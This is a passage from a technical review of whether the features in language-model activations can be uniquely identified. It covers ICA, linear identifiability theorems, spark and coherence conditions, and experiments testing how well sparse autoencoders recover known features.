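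In all three models, random directions were close to Gaussian, SAE decoder directions were clearly less so, and ICA directions were the least Gaussian. The SAE result is more informative than the ICA result, because ICA optimises for non-Gaussianity, while SAE training does not reward kurtosis. The SAE result also fits the calculation above, in which feature directions stand out from a nearly Gaussian background.

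An expert annotator gave high-confidence labels to 127 of 150 randomly sampled ICA components. A second expert tested these labels on new sentences and found full support for 121 of them. For example, a component labelled "after" scored about 22 in magnitude on that word in "The puppy ran after the ball", but only 1.5 on "through" when it replaced "after". Most of the components clearly respond to recognisable patterns. However, the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues also scored well on interpretability, so good labels do not show that the network itself uses these axes.

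Comparing ICA with SAEs gives more reason for caution. Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the most similar direction in a public SAE for the same layer. The median cosine similarity among the sampled components was between 0.42 and 0.44 in each model, far below the usual threshold of 0.7. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, some ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while SAE latents mostly peaked on single words. At most one of these decompositions can be completely right. ICA cannot return more components than there are dimensions, so if the network uses superposition, ICA must miss or merge some features. Real features are also unlikely to be fully independent, and ICA returns components even when they are not.

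### What identical predictions determine

Training could also be a source of uniqueness, if two networks that learn the same task must arrive at the same activation vectors. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that they do, up to a linear map, for the last layer of many models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3.

In these models, the probability of output y after input x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the last activation vector and g(y) is a vector that the model has learned for each possible output, such as a token. The proof compares two models, f with g and f′ with g′, that assign the same probabilities to all outputs:

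1. For any two tokens a and b, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x). This number must be the same in both models.
2. Let M be the number of dimensions. Pick M pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent in each model, and make these vectors the columns of the matrices L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input.
3. Both matrices are invertible, so f′(x) = Bf(x), where B = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same for every input.

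The second step requires at least M + 1 tokens, which language models easily have. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions.

The theorem cannot be strengthened to single out axes. For any invertible B, replacing f with Bf and g with (Bᵀ)⁻¹g leaves every dot product unchanged, and therefore all the model's predictions. This is the same freedom as in Az = (AR⁻¹)(Rz), so even perfect knowledge of a model's predictions does not determine its individual features.

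Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the models' last-layer vectors were much closer to linear maps of one another than their vectors from three earlier layers were. The theorem does not cover those earlier layers. In small image models, the match improved with more data and wider networks.

However, the proof assumes exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained models never have. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that two models can have nearly equal probabilities even when no linear map takes one model's activation vectors to the other's. It constructs two classifiers whose activation vectors form the same clusters in different arrangements, with each cluster still closest in direction to its own label's vector. As the label vectors grow longer, both classifiers put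 almost all probability on the same label. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, therefore goes to zero, while the activation vectors remain as different as before. The paper also reports a similar mismatch between real image classifiers that perform about equally well. In tests on artificial data, wider networks were more alike, so the problem may be smaller in large models.

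*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to inner layers. If two networks compute the same outputs, and the layers above a given layer neither stretch nor shrink distances much, the activation vectors at that layer agree up to a rotation, a reflection or a shift, plus a small error. The error grows with the amount of stretching. In principle, whitening and ICA can then remove the rotation, leaving only the order and sign of the components undetermined.

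In practice, ICA removed only part of it. The researchers compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The table gives the average distance between matched activation vectors, as a fraction of the width of the whole set.

| How the two models were aligned | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| Reordering the axes | 0.219 |
| ICA on each model separately | 0.202 |
| Best rotation, using paired activations | 0.150 |
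| Best linear map, using paired activations | 0.131 |

For the language models, ICA achieved a quarter of the improvement that the best rotation did. It achieved 59% for a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of their input. By this measure, the language models share much of their geometry but few of their individual axes. This may be because the features are too numerous or too dependent on one another for ICA to have a single clear solution.

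### What labels add

Labels can identify a feature's direction even when unlabelled data cannot. In the earlier example of two Gaussian factors that are always on, suppose each input is labelled by whether z₁ is positive. The average of z₁ is about 0.8 in the positive group and −0.8 in the other, while the average of z₂ is zero in both. The difference between the two groups' average activation vectors is therefore about 1.6a₁, which points exactly along the first feature's direction.

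The same procedure works equally well for an arbitrary mixture. If the labels record whether z₁ + z₂ is positive, the difference between the averages points along a₁ + a₂. Success shows that the chosen concept can be read from the activation vector, but not that the network represents it as a separate feature. Unbalanced labels can also distort the direction. If the French texts in a sample contain more questions than the other texts, the difference will include some of the "question" direction.

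A linear probe does not depend on how we split the activation vector, because it acts on the vector directly. It can also be converted between models with identical predictions. If f′ = Bf, a probe w for the first model becomes (Bᵀ)⁻¹w for the second and gives the same output on every input.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general theorem that also covers models with different numbers of dimensions. The paper defines a concept by the model's answers to a question placed after the text, such as "Is the text written in English?" The concept is linearly readable if a linear probe on the text alone gives the same probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model does after the question. Under the theorem's conditions, a concept is linearly readable either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none. The main condition is that the probe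 uses only the part of the activation vector that affects these probabilities, because models with the same probabilities can differ arbitrarily in the rest. Like the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, this one requires exactly equal probabilities.

The choice of axes matters once a classifier is limited to a few coordinates. Sparse probing uses labels to pick the k coordinates that best separate two classes, then trains a probe on those alone. Liu and Han found that ICA components did consistently better than principal components on eight datasets and were competitive with SAE latents. PCA and ICA carry nearly the same information when all coordinates are available, so the gap between them comes mostly from the choice of axes.

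Nelson and colleagues tested the choice of axes more directly, on the activation vectors of a model trained on microscope images of cells. They used decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time, to tell cells with an edited gene from unedited ones. For the gene MTOR, the trees scored 0.690 on whitened vectors, 0.705 after ICA and 0.679 after a random rotation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rotation preserves information, so the ICA axes were somewhat better aligned with the biology than random ones. But this test only works for concepts that someone has labeled. Finding other features still requires an assumption about the code, such as independence or sparsity.

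## When does sparsity make the decomposition unique?

Sparsity can single out one decomposition if few enough features are on at once and they occur in varied enough combinations. Three directions in a plane show why the number matters: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). If only one feature is on at a time, every activation vector lies on one of three lines through the origin. The vector (3, 4), for example, lies on the third line, and 5d₃ is the only way to write it with a single direction. If two features can be on at once, the vector (3, 8) has three codes:

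(3, 8) = 3d₁ + 8d₂ = −3d₁ + 10d₃ = 4d₂ + 5d₃

Any two of these directions span the plane, so each pair gives a code for every vector in the plane. Most SAEs do not allow negative activations, which rules out the code with −3 here, but two codes remain.

### The spark condition

The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. Suppose an activation vector has two different k-sparse codes, z and z′, so that Az = Az′. Then A(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. So some set of at most 2k directions is linearly dependent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero even though the weights are not all zero.

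The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, no vector can have two different k-sparse codes. If it is 2k or less, some vector has two, because a weighted sum of at most 2k directions equals zero, and splitting its terms across the equals sign, with at most k on each side, gives two codes for the same vector. In the plane, 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂ − d₃ = 0, so the spark is 3. That is more than 2 but less than 4, so codes are unique with one active feature but not with two.

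At most n directions can be linearly independent in n dimensions. A dictionary with at least 2k directions can therefore meet the spark condition only if 2k ≤ n, so the number of active features can be at most half the number of dimensions. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every dictionary within this limit meets the condition. If the features in GPT-2 Small had random directions in its 768 dimensions, codes with up to 384 active features would be unique, no matter how many features there were in total. SAEs usually have a few dozen active latents, so superposition alone does not make their codes ambiguous.

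Learned dictionaries can be exceptions, however, because two latents with exactly opposite directions are linearly dependent, which lowers the spark to 2. Nelson and colleagues point out that SAEs that allow only positive activations often learn nearly opposite pairs. If a pair were exactly opposite, the SAE could represent 2d either as two units of d or as three units of d plus one unit of −d.

### When the dictionary is unknown

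The spark condition applies to a known dictionary, as in compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs sparse signals from a small number of known measurements. It needs a number of measurements roughly proportional to k log(m/k), where m is the number of directions. An SAE's dictionary is unknown, so training has to infer both the directions and the codes from the activation vectors.

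Olshausen and Field introduced this approach for photographs of natural scenes in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996). They looked for a set of patterns that could be combined, a few at a time, to build images. These patterns resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex, which respond to a particular position, orientation and scale. Their notion of sparsity was looser than k-sparsity. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* explains that each pattern's strength only had to be very small or very large more often than a Gaussian variable would be.

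Later researchers found similar patterns using different algorithms and image collections. Garfinkle and Hillar take this as a hint that the patterns come from the images rather than the method. A uniqueness theorem could explain why the results agree.

Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove a uniqueness theorem in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* They show that there is a set of k·C(m, k)² sparse codes, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of m, that works for every dictionary A meeting the spark condition. If A turns these codes into activation vectors, and another dictionary B with m directions reproduces all those vectors with k-sparse codes, then B contains the same directions as A, up to order and scale, and its codes match in the same way.

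B does not have to meet the spark condition, which an earlier theorem required. Any method that fits such data with k-sparse codes therefore recovers the true features.

The case k = 1 needs only m vectors, one along each true direction:

1. B must represent each vector with a single direction, so every true direction aᵢ is a multiple of some direction in B.
2. The multiple cannot be zero, because aᵢ is not zero.
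3. Two true directions cannot be multiples of the same direction in B. They would then be parallel, which the spark condition forbids.
4. The m true directions therefore match m different directions in B. Since B has only m directions, the two dictionaries are the same up to order and scale.

For larger k, an input reveals only a mixture of directions, so the proof first matches subspaces and then works down to single directions. With four features, two of them on at once, and at least four dimensions, it goes as follows:

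1. There are six pairs of true directions, and each pair spans a plane. Take 12 vectors in each plane, no two of them parallel, for a total of 72.
2. B also has six pairs of directions. By the pigeonhole principle, at least one of these pairs must account for two of the 12 vectors from a given plane. Two vectors that are not parallel determine a plane, so this pair in B spans the same plane as the true pair.
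3. The spark condition makes the six true planes different from one another. They therefore match six different pairs in B, which is all the pairs it has.
4. Pick any direction b in B and two pairs that contain it. Both of their planes contain b, and both are also true planes. The spark condition ensures that two true planes can meet along a line only if their pairs share a direction, so b must lie along that shared direction.

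Repeating the last step for every direction in B completes the match. For k > 2, the same step reduces the matched subspaces from k dimensions to k − 1, and we repeat it until only lines remain. Once the dictionaries match, the spark condition ensures that the codes match too.

### How many samples are enough?

The 72 vectors in this example work for every dictionary that meets the spark condition. For a dictionary fixed in advance and strengths then drawn at random, Hillar and Sommer need only k + 1 vectors for each combination of features, or 18 in total. With probability one, three of these vectors are linearly dependent only if they come from the same true pair. A pair of directions in B can therefore account for at most three vectors, and for three only if they all come from the same true pair. The six pairs in B must account for all 18 vectors, so each accounts for exactly three.

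Garfinkle and Hillar later reduced the number for the first case and extended the theorem to noisy data. Their version does not require every combination of features. In the example, the four pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1} are enough, with seven vectors each. The table compares the three counts.

| Features (m) | Active at once (k) | Possible combinations | Every dictionary, k·C(m, k)² | Random strengths, (k + 1)·C(m, k) | Fewer combinations, m(k − 1)·C(m, k) + m |
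|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 72 | 18 | 28 |
| 100 | 5 | 75 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 450 million | 30 billion |
| 4,096 | 20 | 7 × 10⁵³ | 10¹⁰⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁵⁵ | 5 × 10⁵⁸ |

A dictionary with 4,096 directions is small for an SAE. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs of this size on 512 million tokens of text, far fewer than any of the counts in the last row.

These numbers of samples are sufficient for uniqueness, but nobody has shown that they are necessary, and how many sparse coding needs remains an open problem. The numbers are large because the pigeonhole argument has to cover a rival dictionary that spreads the samples over all its possible combinations. Garfinkle and Hillar show that a moderate amount of data is enough if the rival uses only a moderate number of combinations. In their simulations of small cases, the probability of success approached one with a small fraction of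 the samples that the guarantee requires.

### As many features as dimensions

Much better bounds exist for complete dictionaries, which have exactly as many directions as dimensions. The only alternatives to a complete dictionary A are the dictionaries AR⁻¹ with codes Rz, for an invertible matrix R. R must keep every k-sparse code k-sparse, and Hillar and Sommer prove that when k is less than the number of dimensions, only reordering and rescaling do this.

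Squires and Ravikumar (2026) turn this idea into a general method in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. They ask which transformations satisfy both the assumptions about the codes and the assumptions about how codes produce activation vectors. If only trivial transformations satisfy both sets of assumptions, the features are identifiable. The method yields the known results for both sparse dictionaries and independent component analysis.

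*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) proves that about n log n samples are enough to determine a complete dictionary in n dimensions. In its model, each feature is on independently with the same small probability, and its strength is random and as likely to be negative as positive. For 768 dimensions, n log n is about 5,100, though the theorem multiplies this by an unspecified constant. If each feature is on for only one sample in n, no method could do much better, because it takes about n log n samples to see every feature at least once.

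Their proof uses the values of one feature across all inputs rather than the values of all features on one input. A mixture of two rare features is nonzero on nearly twice as many inputs as either alone. In a complete dictionary, every weighted sum of the neurons is a mixture of features, and every feature is a weighted sum of the neurons. One can therefore find the features by searching for the weighted sums that are zero most often. This argument depends on how often each feature is on, rather than on a fixed limit on how many features are on at once.

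Finding the decomposition can be hard even when it is unique. Spielman and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm, which replaces the count of nonzero entries with the sum of absolute values. Their guarantee requires at most about √n active features at once and about n² log² n samples. In 768 dimensions, that is about 28 features and 26 million samples, again ignoring constants. They conjecture that n log n samples would be enough for the algorithm too. The limit on active features is harder to remove, because they prove that algorithms of this type fail when their number reaches the order of √(n log n).

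The argument does not apply to superposition. An exact linear probe for one feature must be perpendicular to all other feature directions. When there are more features than dimensions, those directions usually span the whole space, so no such probe exists.

### Directions that are almost dependent

The spark condition only distinguishes dependent from independent directions, which is not enough for real activation vectors because they are noisy. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1) are independent but less than 6 degrees apart, so noise of length 0.05 can make one look like the other. A useful guarantee therefore has to account for how close the directions are to being dependent.

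The simplest measure is coherence, written μ, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different directions. It gives a lower limit on the spark. Suppose that s directions of length one are dependent, so that z₁a₁ + … + z_s a_s = 0, and let z₁ be the weight with the largest absolute value. Taking the dot product of the sum with a₁ gives

|z₁| = |z₂(a₂ · a₁) + … + z_s(a_s · a₁)| ≤ (s − 1)μ|z₁|

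so s is at least 1 + 1/μ. All k-sparse codes are therefore unique if 2k < 1 + 1/μ, which is the same as

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

Under this condition, two methods can also compute the codes efficiently. Basis pursuit finds the exact reconstruction with the smallest sum of absolute strengths, and orthogonal matching pursuit adds one direction at a time. *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) gives the standard result that both recover every k-sparse code when μ < 1/(2k − 1). With noise, a variant of basis pursuit recovers the codes approximately if μ < 1/(4k − 1).

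For k = 20, the first bound requires a coherence below 0.026. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity near 0.036, which already exceeds this limit. Coherence is set by the most similar pair, whose similarity is about 0.19 among 4,096 random directions, so the bound guarantees uniqueness for only about three active features. Even the best arrangement of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.0325, so the bound can never cover more than 15 active features at this size.

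Refinements help only a little. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay* (Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen, 2014) shows that the bound for orthogonal matching pursuit rises towards 1/k when some active features are much stronger than others. For k = 20 that is 0.05, still well below 0.19. The paper also proves that coherence alone cannot give a better guarantee for orthogonal matching pursuit or orthogonal least squares. Joel Tropp studied typical codes instead of the worst case and showed that basis pursuit often succeeds with far more active features. But the constants in his theorem are too large for it to guarantee recovery with the random dictionary above.

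The restricted isometry property (RIP) looks at whole sets of directions instead of pairs. A dictionary has this property at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. In other words, any small set of directions is nearly orthogonal, so that the length of a code is close to the length of the vector it produces. To compare two k-sparse codes, one needs the property for their difference, which has up to 2k nonzero entries. If δ is below 1 for all such differences, k-sparse codes are unique. They are also stable. At δ = 0.5, two codes that each reconstruct a vector with an error of at most ε differ from each other by at most 2.8ε.

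Random directions do better under RIP. A typical set of 40 random directions in 768 dimensions changes squared lengths by a factor between about 0.6 and 1.5. This corresponds to a δ of about 0.5, which is small enough for codes with 20 active features. However, RIP must hold for every set of 40 directions, and a dictionary of 4,096 directions has about 3 × 10⁹⁶ such sets. In *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* (2012), Tillmann and Pfetsch prove that computing the best δ is NP-hard, as is computing the spark, so there is probably no efficient method that works for all dictionaries. Coherence is easy to compute, but as the example shows, it can be far too pessimistic.

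A unique sparse decomposition is therefore possible for language models, but no current theorem proves that a real SAE has one. Random dictionaries fail the coherence test and still have unique codes, so failing it is not evidence of ambiguity. But the directions in a trained model are not random, and related features may lie close together. If those features also tend to be active at the same time, the sets that matter most will be worse conditioned than typical random sets. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that occur together tended to be at right angles, but it is unclear whether this is true of large models. Nelson and colleagues make the problem more tractable with an approximate RIP, which covers only combinations of features that occur in the data.

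### What the theorems assume

The uniqueness theorems for overcomplete dictionaries assume that codes are exactly sparse, noise is small, the method has found the best fit, and features occur in varied combinations.

Exact sparsity means that all but k strengths are zero, not just small. If a hundred features are each slightly on, the code is not 20-sparse, even if 20 features account for most of the vector. The basic theorem of Hillar and Sommer also assumes that B has the right number of directions, a number nobody knows for a language model. Garfinkle and Hillar relax this assumption. A dictionary with too few directions cannot fit the data, while each surplus direction may reduce the number of true features guaranteed by one or more. In the best case of their theorem, a dictionary with 4,500 directions still contains at least 3,692 of 4,096 true ones. Once the dictionary is twice the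 true size, the theorem no longer guarantees that it contains any of them.

Garfinkle and Hillar prove that, below a certain noise level, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to the noise. The constant of proportionality grows as the relevant sets of directions come closer to being linearly dependent. SAEs leave a considerable reconstruction error. On activation vectors of length one from Pythia-160M, the standard TopK SAE of Nelson and colleagues had a mean squared error of 0.166, about a sixth of the squared length. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a result that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error must have a spark above 2k, but real SAEs do not meet the zero-error condition.

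The theorems also describe which dictionaries fit the data, but they do not show that training will find one. Hillar and Sommer point out that the training problem is usually non-convex, so an algorithm can stop at a local optimum far from the best solution. A poor dictionary found this way does not contradict the theorems, because it fits the data less well than the true one.

### Features that always occur together

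The assumption about combinations can fail even with perfect sparsity, no noise and unlimited data. Suppose two features lie along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). They always turn on and off together, but their strengths vary independently. Their vectors fill a plane, and any two directions that span it describe the data equally well. With strengths 4 and 2, for example, the vector is (4, 2, 0). The diagonal directions b₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and b₂ = (1, −1, 0)/√2 give the same vector as 4.24b₁ + 1.41b₂. Both codes have two active features, so sparsity identifies the plane but not the two directions in it.

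To separate the two features, we need inputs where one is active without the other. If a code may have two active features, an input with only the first feature is not enough, because (4, 0, 0) also equals 2.83b₁ + 2.83b₂, a sum of two diagonals. An input that also contains a third feature along (0, 0, 1), such as (4, 0, 5), rules out the diagonals, because they need three directions to represent it while the true dictionary needs only two.

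Garfinkle and Hillar's general requirement is that the combinations containing a given feature have only that feature in common. Nelson and colleagues similarly assume that, for any given feature, two inputs can share that feature and no other. Peng and colleagues' theorem on atomic features also requires varied codes.

These conditions also exclude some pairs of features that do not always occur together. Suppose "Paris" is on only when "city" is on, but "city" often occurs without "Paris". Let "city" lie along (1, 0) and "Paris" along (0, 1), so that an input with strengths 5 and 2 is (5, 2). A rival dictionary that keeps the "city" direction but replaces the "Paris" direction with (1, 1)/√2 would represent this input with strengths 3 and 2.83. Both codes have two active features, and inputs without "Paris" have the same code in both dictionaries. Counting active features therefore cannot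 distinguish the dictionaries as long as "city" is always the stronger feature. An L1 penalty favors the rival dictionary, because the strengths add up to 5.83 in its code and 7 in the true one.

A feature that is on for every input is on whenever any other feature is, just as "city" is on whenever "Paris" is. Sparsity can identify the always-on feature's direction, but it can identify every other feature's direction only up to adding some multiple of that direction. If the always-on feature's strength never changes, the SAE can represent it with the offset c, which removes the uncertainty. If its strength varies independently of the other features, that independence can still identify the true directions, because in a rival code like the one above, the always-on feature would weaken whenever another feature came on.

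## Do sparse autoencoders recover the true features when these are known?

On artificial data, where researchers choose the features, SAEs have recovered anywhere from nearly all the true directions to almost none. The uniqueness theorems concern dictionaries that give the best possible fit to data that is exactly sparse, and a trained SAE differs from this ideal in several ways. Its encoder computes the code in a single step, and in most designs the activations cannot be negative. Training can stop at a poor solution, the reconstruction is never perfect, and the developer has to guess how many latents should be active.

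### What a one-step encoder misses

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. The directions are 120 degrees apart, so any two have a dot product of −0.5. One input has strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Because the three directions add up to zero, the 0.3 that all three strengths share cancels out, and the activation vector is the same as for strengths 0.4, 0.2 and 0. No method can recover the lost 0.3, but a good one could still find the remaining 0.4 and 0.2.

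An encoder that uses the true directions takes the dot product of the activation vector with each of them:

- first feature: 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3
- second feature: 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0
- third feature: −0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = −0.3

After ReLU, the code is (0.3, 0, 0), so it misses the second feature even though the SAE has a perfect dictionary. A method that subtracted the first feature's contribution and then searched the remainder would have found it.

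Features with opposite directions can also partly cancel. If their strengths are 1.0 and 0.8, only 0.2 of the stronger one is left in the activation vector. A third feature at right angles to both, with strength 0.5, then looks like the strongest of the three, although it is the weakest. A better encoder would not help here, because the activation vector does not contain the original strengths.

Cui and colleagues prove that these problems disappear when features are extremely rare. They assume that the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features, uses the same weights in the encoder and the decoder, has no offsets, and trains on reconstruction error alone. They also assume that the features are independent, equally likely to be on, and never negative, and that no two directions have a positive dot product. As the probability of a feature being on approaches zero, the true directions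 become an optimal solution, because almost every input has at most one active feature. The readings of all other features are then zero or negative, and ReLU removes them. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, this solution is unique up to order.

This theorem covers much less superposition than people usually assume language models have. An n-dimensional space can hold at most 2n directions if no two have a positive dot product, while SAEs commonly have 16 to 64 latents per dimension. SAEs also have dozens of active latents per input rather than one. The theorem is more useful for explaining why rarity helps recovery. In a simulation with 200 features and 20 dimensions, Cui and colleagues found that each latent responded to fewer true features as the features became rarer.

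### Training that stops in the wrong place

Training may not reach a good solution even when one exists. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case described earlier, in which two features never occur together and one latent is active for both, so the other latent stays dead. The best direction for the active latent is then a weighted average of the two features. For example, if the features are equally common and lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the SAE might reconstruct both as (0.5, 0.5).

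Only one latent can be active at a time, and small changes to the weights don't change which one has the higher value, so training stays stuck. Tang and colleagues prove that training can get stuck like this more generally when features are extremely sparse, even if there are enough latents to represent every feature. This helps explain why developers get better results when they reset dead latents during training.

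Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that one training method does reach the true features under certain conditions. Their method, bias adaptation, uses the reconstruction error to train the directions but a separate rule to set each latent's offset:

1. Measure the share of recent inputs on which the latent was active.
2. If this share is above a target, lower the offset, so that the latent fires less often.
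3. If the latent was almost never active, raise the offset.

The practical version divides the latents into groups with different targets, starting at 10% and halving from one group to the next. Different targets suit different features. According to the theory, a latent learns a feature most easily when its target is between the feature's density f and roughly √f. For a feature that is on for 0.1% of inputs, this means a target between 0.1% and about 3%. The upper limit can be lower when there are many more features than dimensions.

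Chen and colleagues prove two results. For the first, which concerns uniqueness, they assume that feature strengths are never negative, that only a few features are on at once, that features are reasonably strong when on, and that their directions are nearly perpendicular. They also assume that features rarely occur together. Among inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be far below 1/√n, where n is the total number of features. Any other decomposition that meets these conditions then has nearly the same directions, except that it may split a feature into several narrower ones.

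The result about training needs further assumptions. The true directions must be random, the features must be about equally common, and the offset must be fixed within a suitable range. The latents must also have so little influence on the reconstruction that each one trains independently of the others. Finally, the SAE must be very wide. If s features of equal strength are on at once and each latent is active on a share p of inputs, the number of latents has to be roughly

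n × (1/p)^s

For 384 features, three of them active at once, and p = 1%, this comes to 384 million latents. In simulations, about three latents per feature were enough. Chen and colleagues explain that latents do influence one another in ordinary training. Once a latent has learned a feature, that feature no longer contributes much to the reconstruction error, so the error would barely fall if another latent learned it too.

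The condition on features that occur together seems harder to avoid. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as the largest overlap approached 1/√256, or about 6%. Language probably has many pairs with far more overlap, such as "Paris" and "city" in the earlier example, which overlap 100%. Unequal densities also reduced recovery. When half of the features were less than 30% as common as the other half, an SAE with a single target recovered far fewer of the rare ones. With several targets, the SAE still learned a good part of the rare features when they were 10% as common.

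### The wrong number of active latents

In most methods, the developer chooses L0, the average number of latents active per input, rather than a target for each latent. The developer sets L0 either directly or through a penalty. Many comparisons of SAEs treat L0 as a free choice, with lower values giving simpler codes and higher values giving better reconstruction.

A small example shows why a low L0 can lead to wrong features. Suppose two features, a and b, are at right angles and both are off for most inputs. Among the other inputs, a alone, b alone, and both together are equally common, and active features always have strength 1. If the SAE may use only one latent per input, the true directions give a squared error of 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. Tilting the latent for a by 32 degrees towards b raises the error on inputs with a alone from 0 to 0.28, but lowers the error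 on inputs with both from 1 to 0.10. The sum over the three kinds of input falls from 1 to 0.38, so minimising the error favours the wrong direction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found this effect in trained SAEs. They used five features with perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions, each on for 40% of inputs, so that two were on at once on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the true solution, the SAE moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of that one feature's direction. When they made the correlations negative, the latents picked up a negative component instead. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error.

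A larger test used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active at once. At an L0 of 5, every latent in the trained SAE mixed features, but its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that used the true directions at the same L0. SAEs are usually compared by reconstruction error at equal sparsity, which here would favor the wrong dictionary. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

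Setting L0 too low early in training can also cause errors that persist after it is corrected. When the researchers raised L0 from 2 to the correct value of 11 during training, many latents remained wrong. When they lowered it from 20 to 11, the SAE recovered the true features. Starting too high is therefore safer when the correct L0 is unknown.

Nobody knows the true number of active features in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose judging L0 indirectly, by the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix the same features become more similar, and in the artificial data this average was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probes also worked best at around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they may well mix correlated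 features.

This measure is better at ruling out low L0 values than at finding the best one. For one Gemma layer, the average barely changed over a wide range of L0 above 200. BatchTopK, which applies the same threshold to all latents after training, may not have a single best L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

### A crowded test

Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs the right number of latents, 3,200, and the right L0, 20, so they did not have to guess either. They used the artificial data described earlier, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and made all strengths positive and usually close to 1. To measure recovery, they compared each true direction with the most similar latent.

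When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but with BatchTopK only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains a series of nested dictionaries, also failed. The three designs that failed explained about 67% of the variance.

Directions unrelated to the data can explain nearly this much variance. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 will have a cosine similarity above 0.25 with any given vector. By a rough calculation, adding those 20 together, all scaled by the same suitable factor, explains about 60% of the variance. The three designs that failed did only slightly better.

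The data are also very hard for a one-step encoder. Each active feature adds noise of about 0.1 to the reading of every other feature, and 20 together add about 0.5. With so many latents, dozens of inactive features will have readings above 1 by chance. Even with the true directions, a TopK encoder that relied on these readings would pick only about 7 of the 20 active features correctly. TopK therefore seems to have learned the right dictionary despite unreliable codes, and its near-perfect score is little evidence of how well it identifies the features in a single input.

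Korznikov and colleagues attribute the advantage of TopK to its strict limit on every input, which leaves training less room to find alternatives. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. The true number of active features varies from input to input, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adapt to this. BatchTopK also recovered every feature in the tests of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso when L0 was right, but the feature directions in those tests were perpendicular. The most obvious difference between the two experiments is crowding, since the data of Korznikov and colleagues have 32 features per dimension.

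In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the features, compared with 7 to 9% for the other three designs, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the features the SAEs found were among the most common. If recovery had strictly followed frequency, TopK would have found the features active on more than about 0.09% of inputs, and the other designs only those active on more than about 3%. The most common 8% of features account for more than half of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. Learning the rest would therefore do little to improve an SAE's reconstruction.

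### When must two runs agree?

Researchers can measure agreement between runs even on real activation vectors, so Nelson and colleagues ask what would guarantee that runs agree on both the dictionary and the codes.

A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, because some dictionaries leave the codes ambiguous, as the theorem mentioned earlier shows. The dictionary in its proof has k perpendicular directions and two more in the plane spanned by the last two of these. Any vector in that plane is a weighted sum of either pair, so an encoder can switch between the pairs without changing the reconstruction. However, all directions in this dictionary lie in a k-dimensional space, which makes it a poor model of a trained SAE. A particular SAE may still have stable codes.

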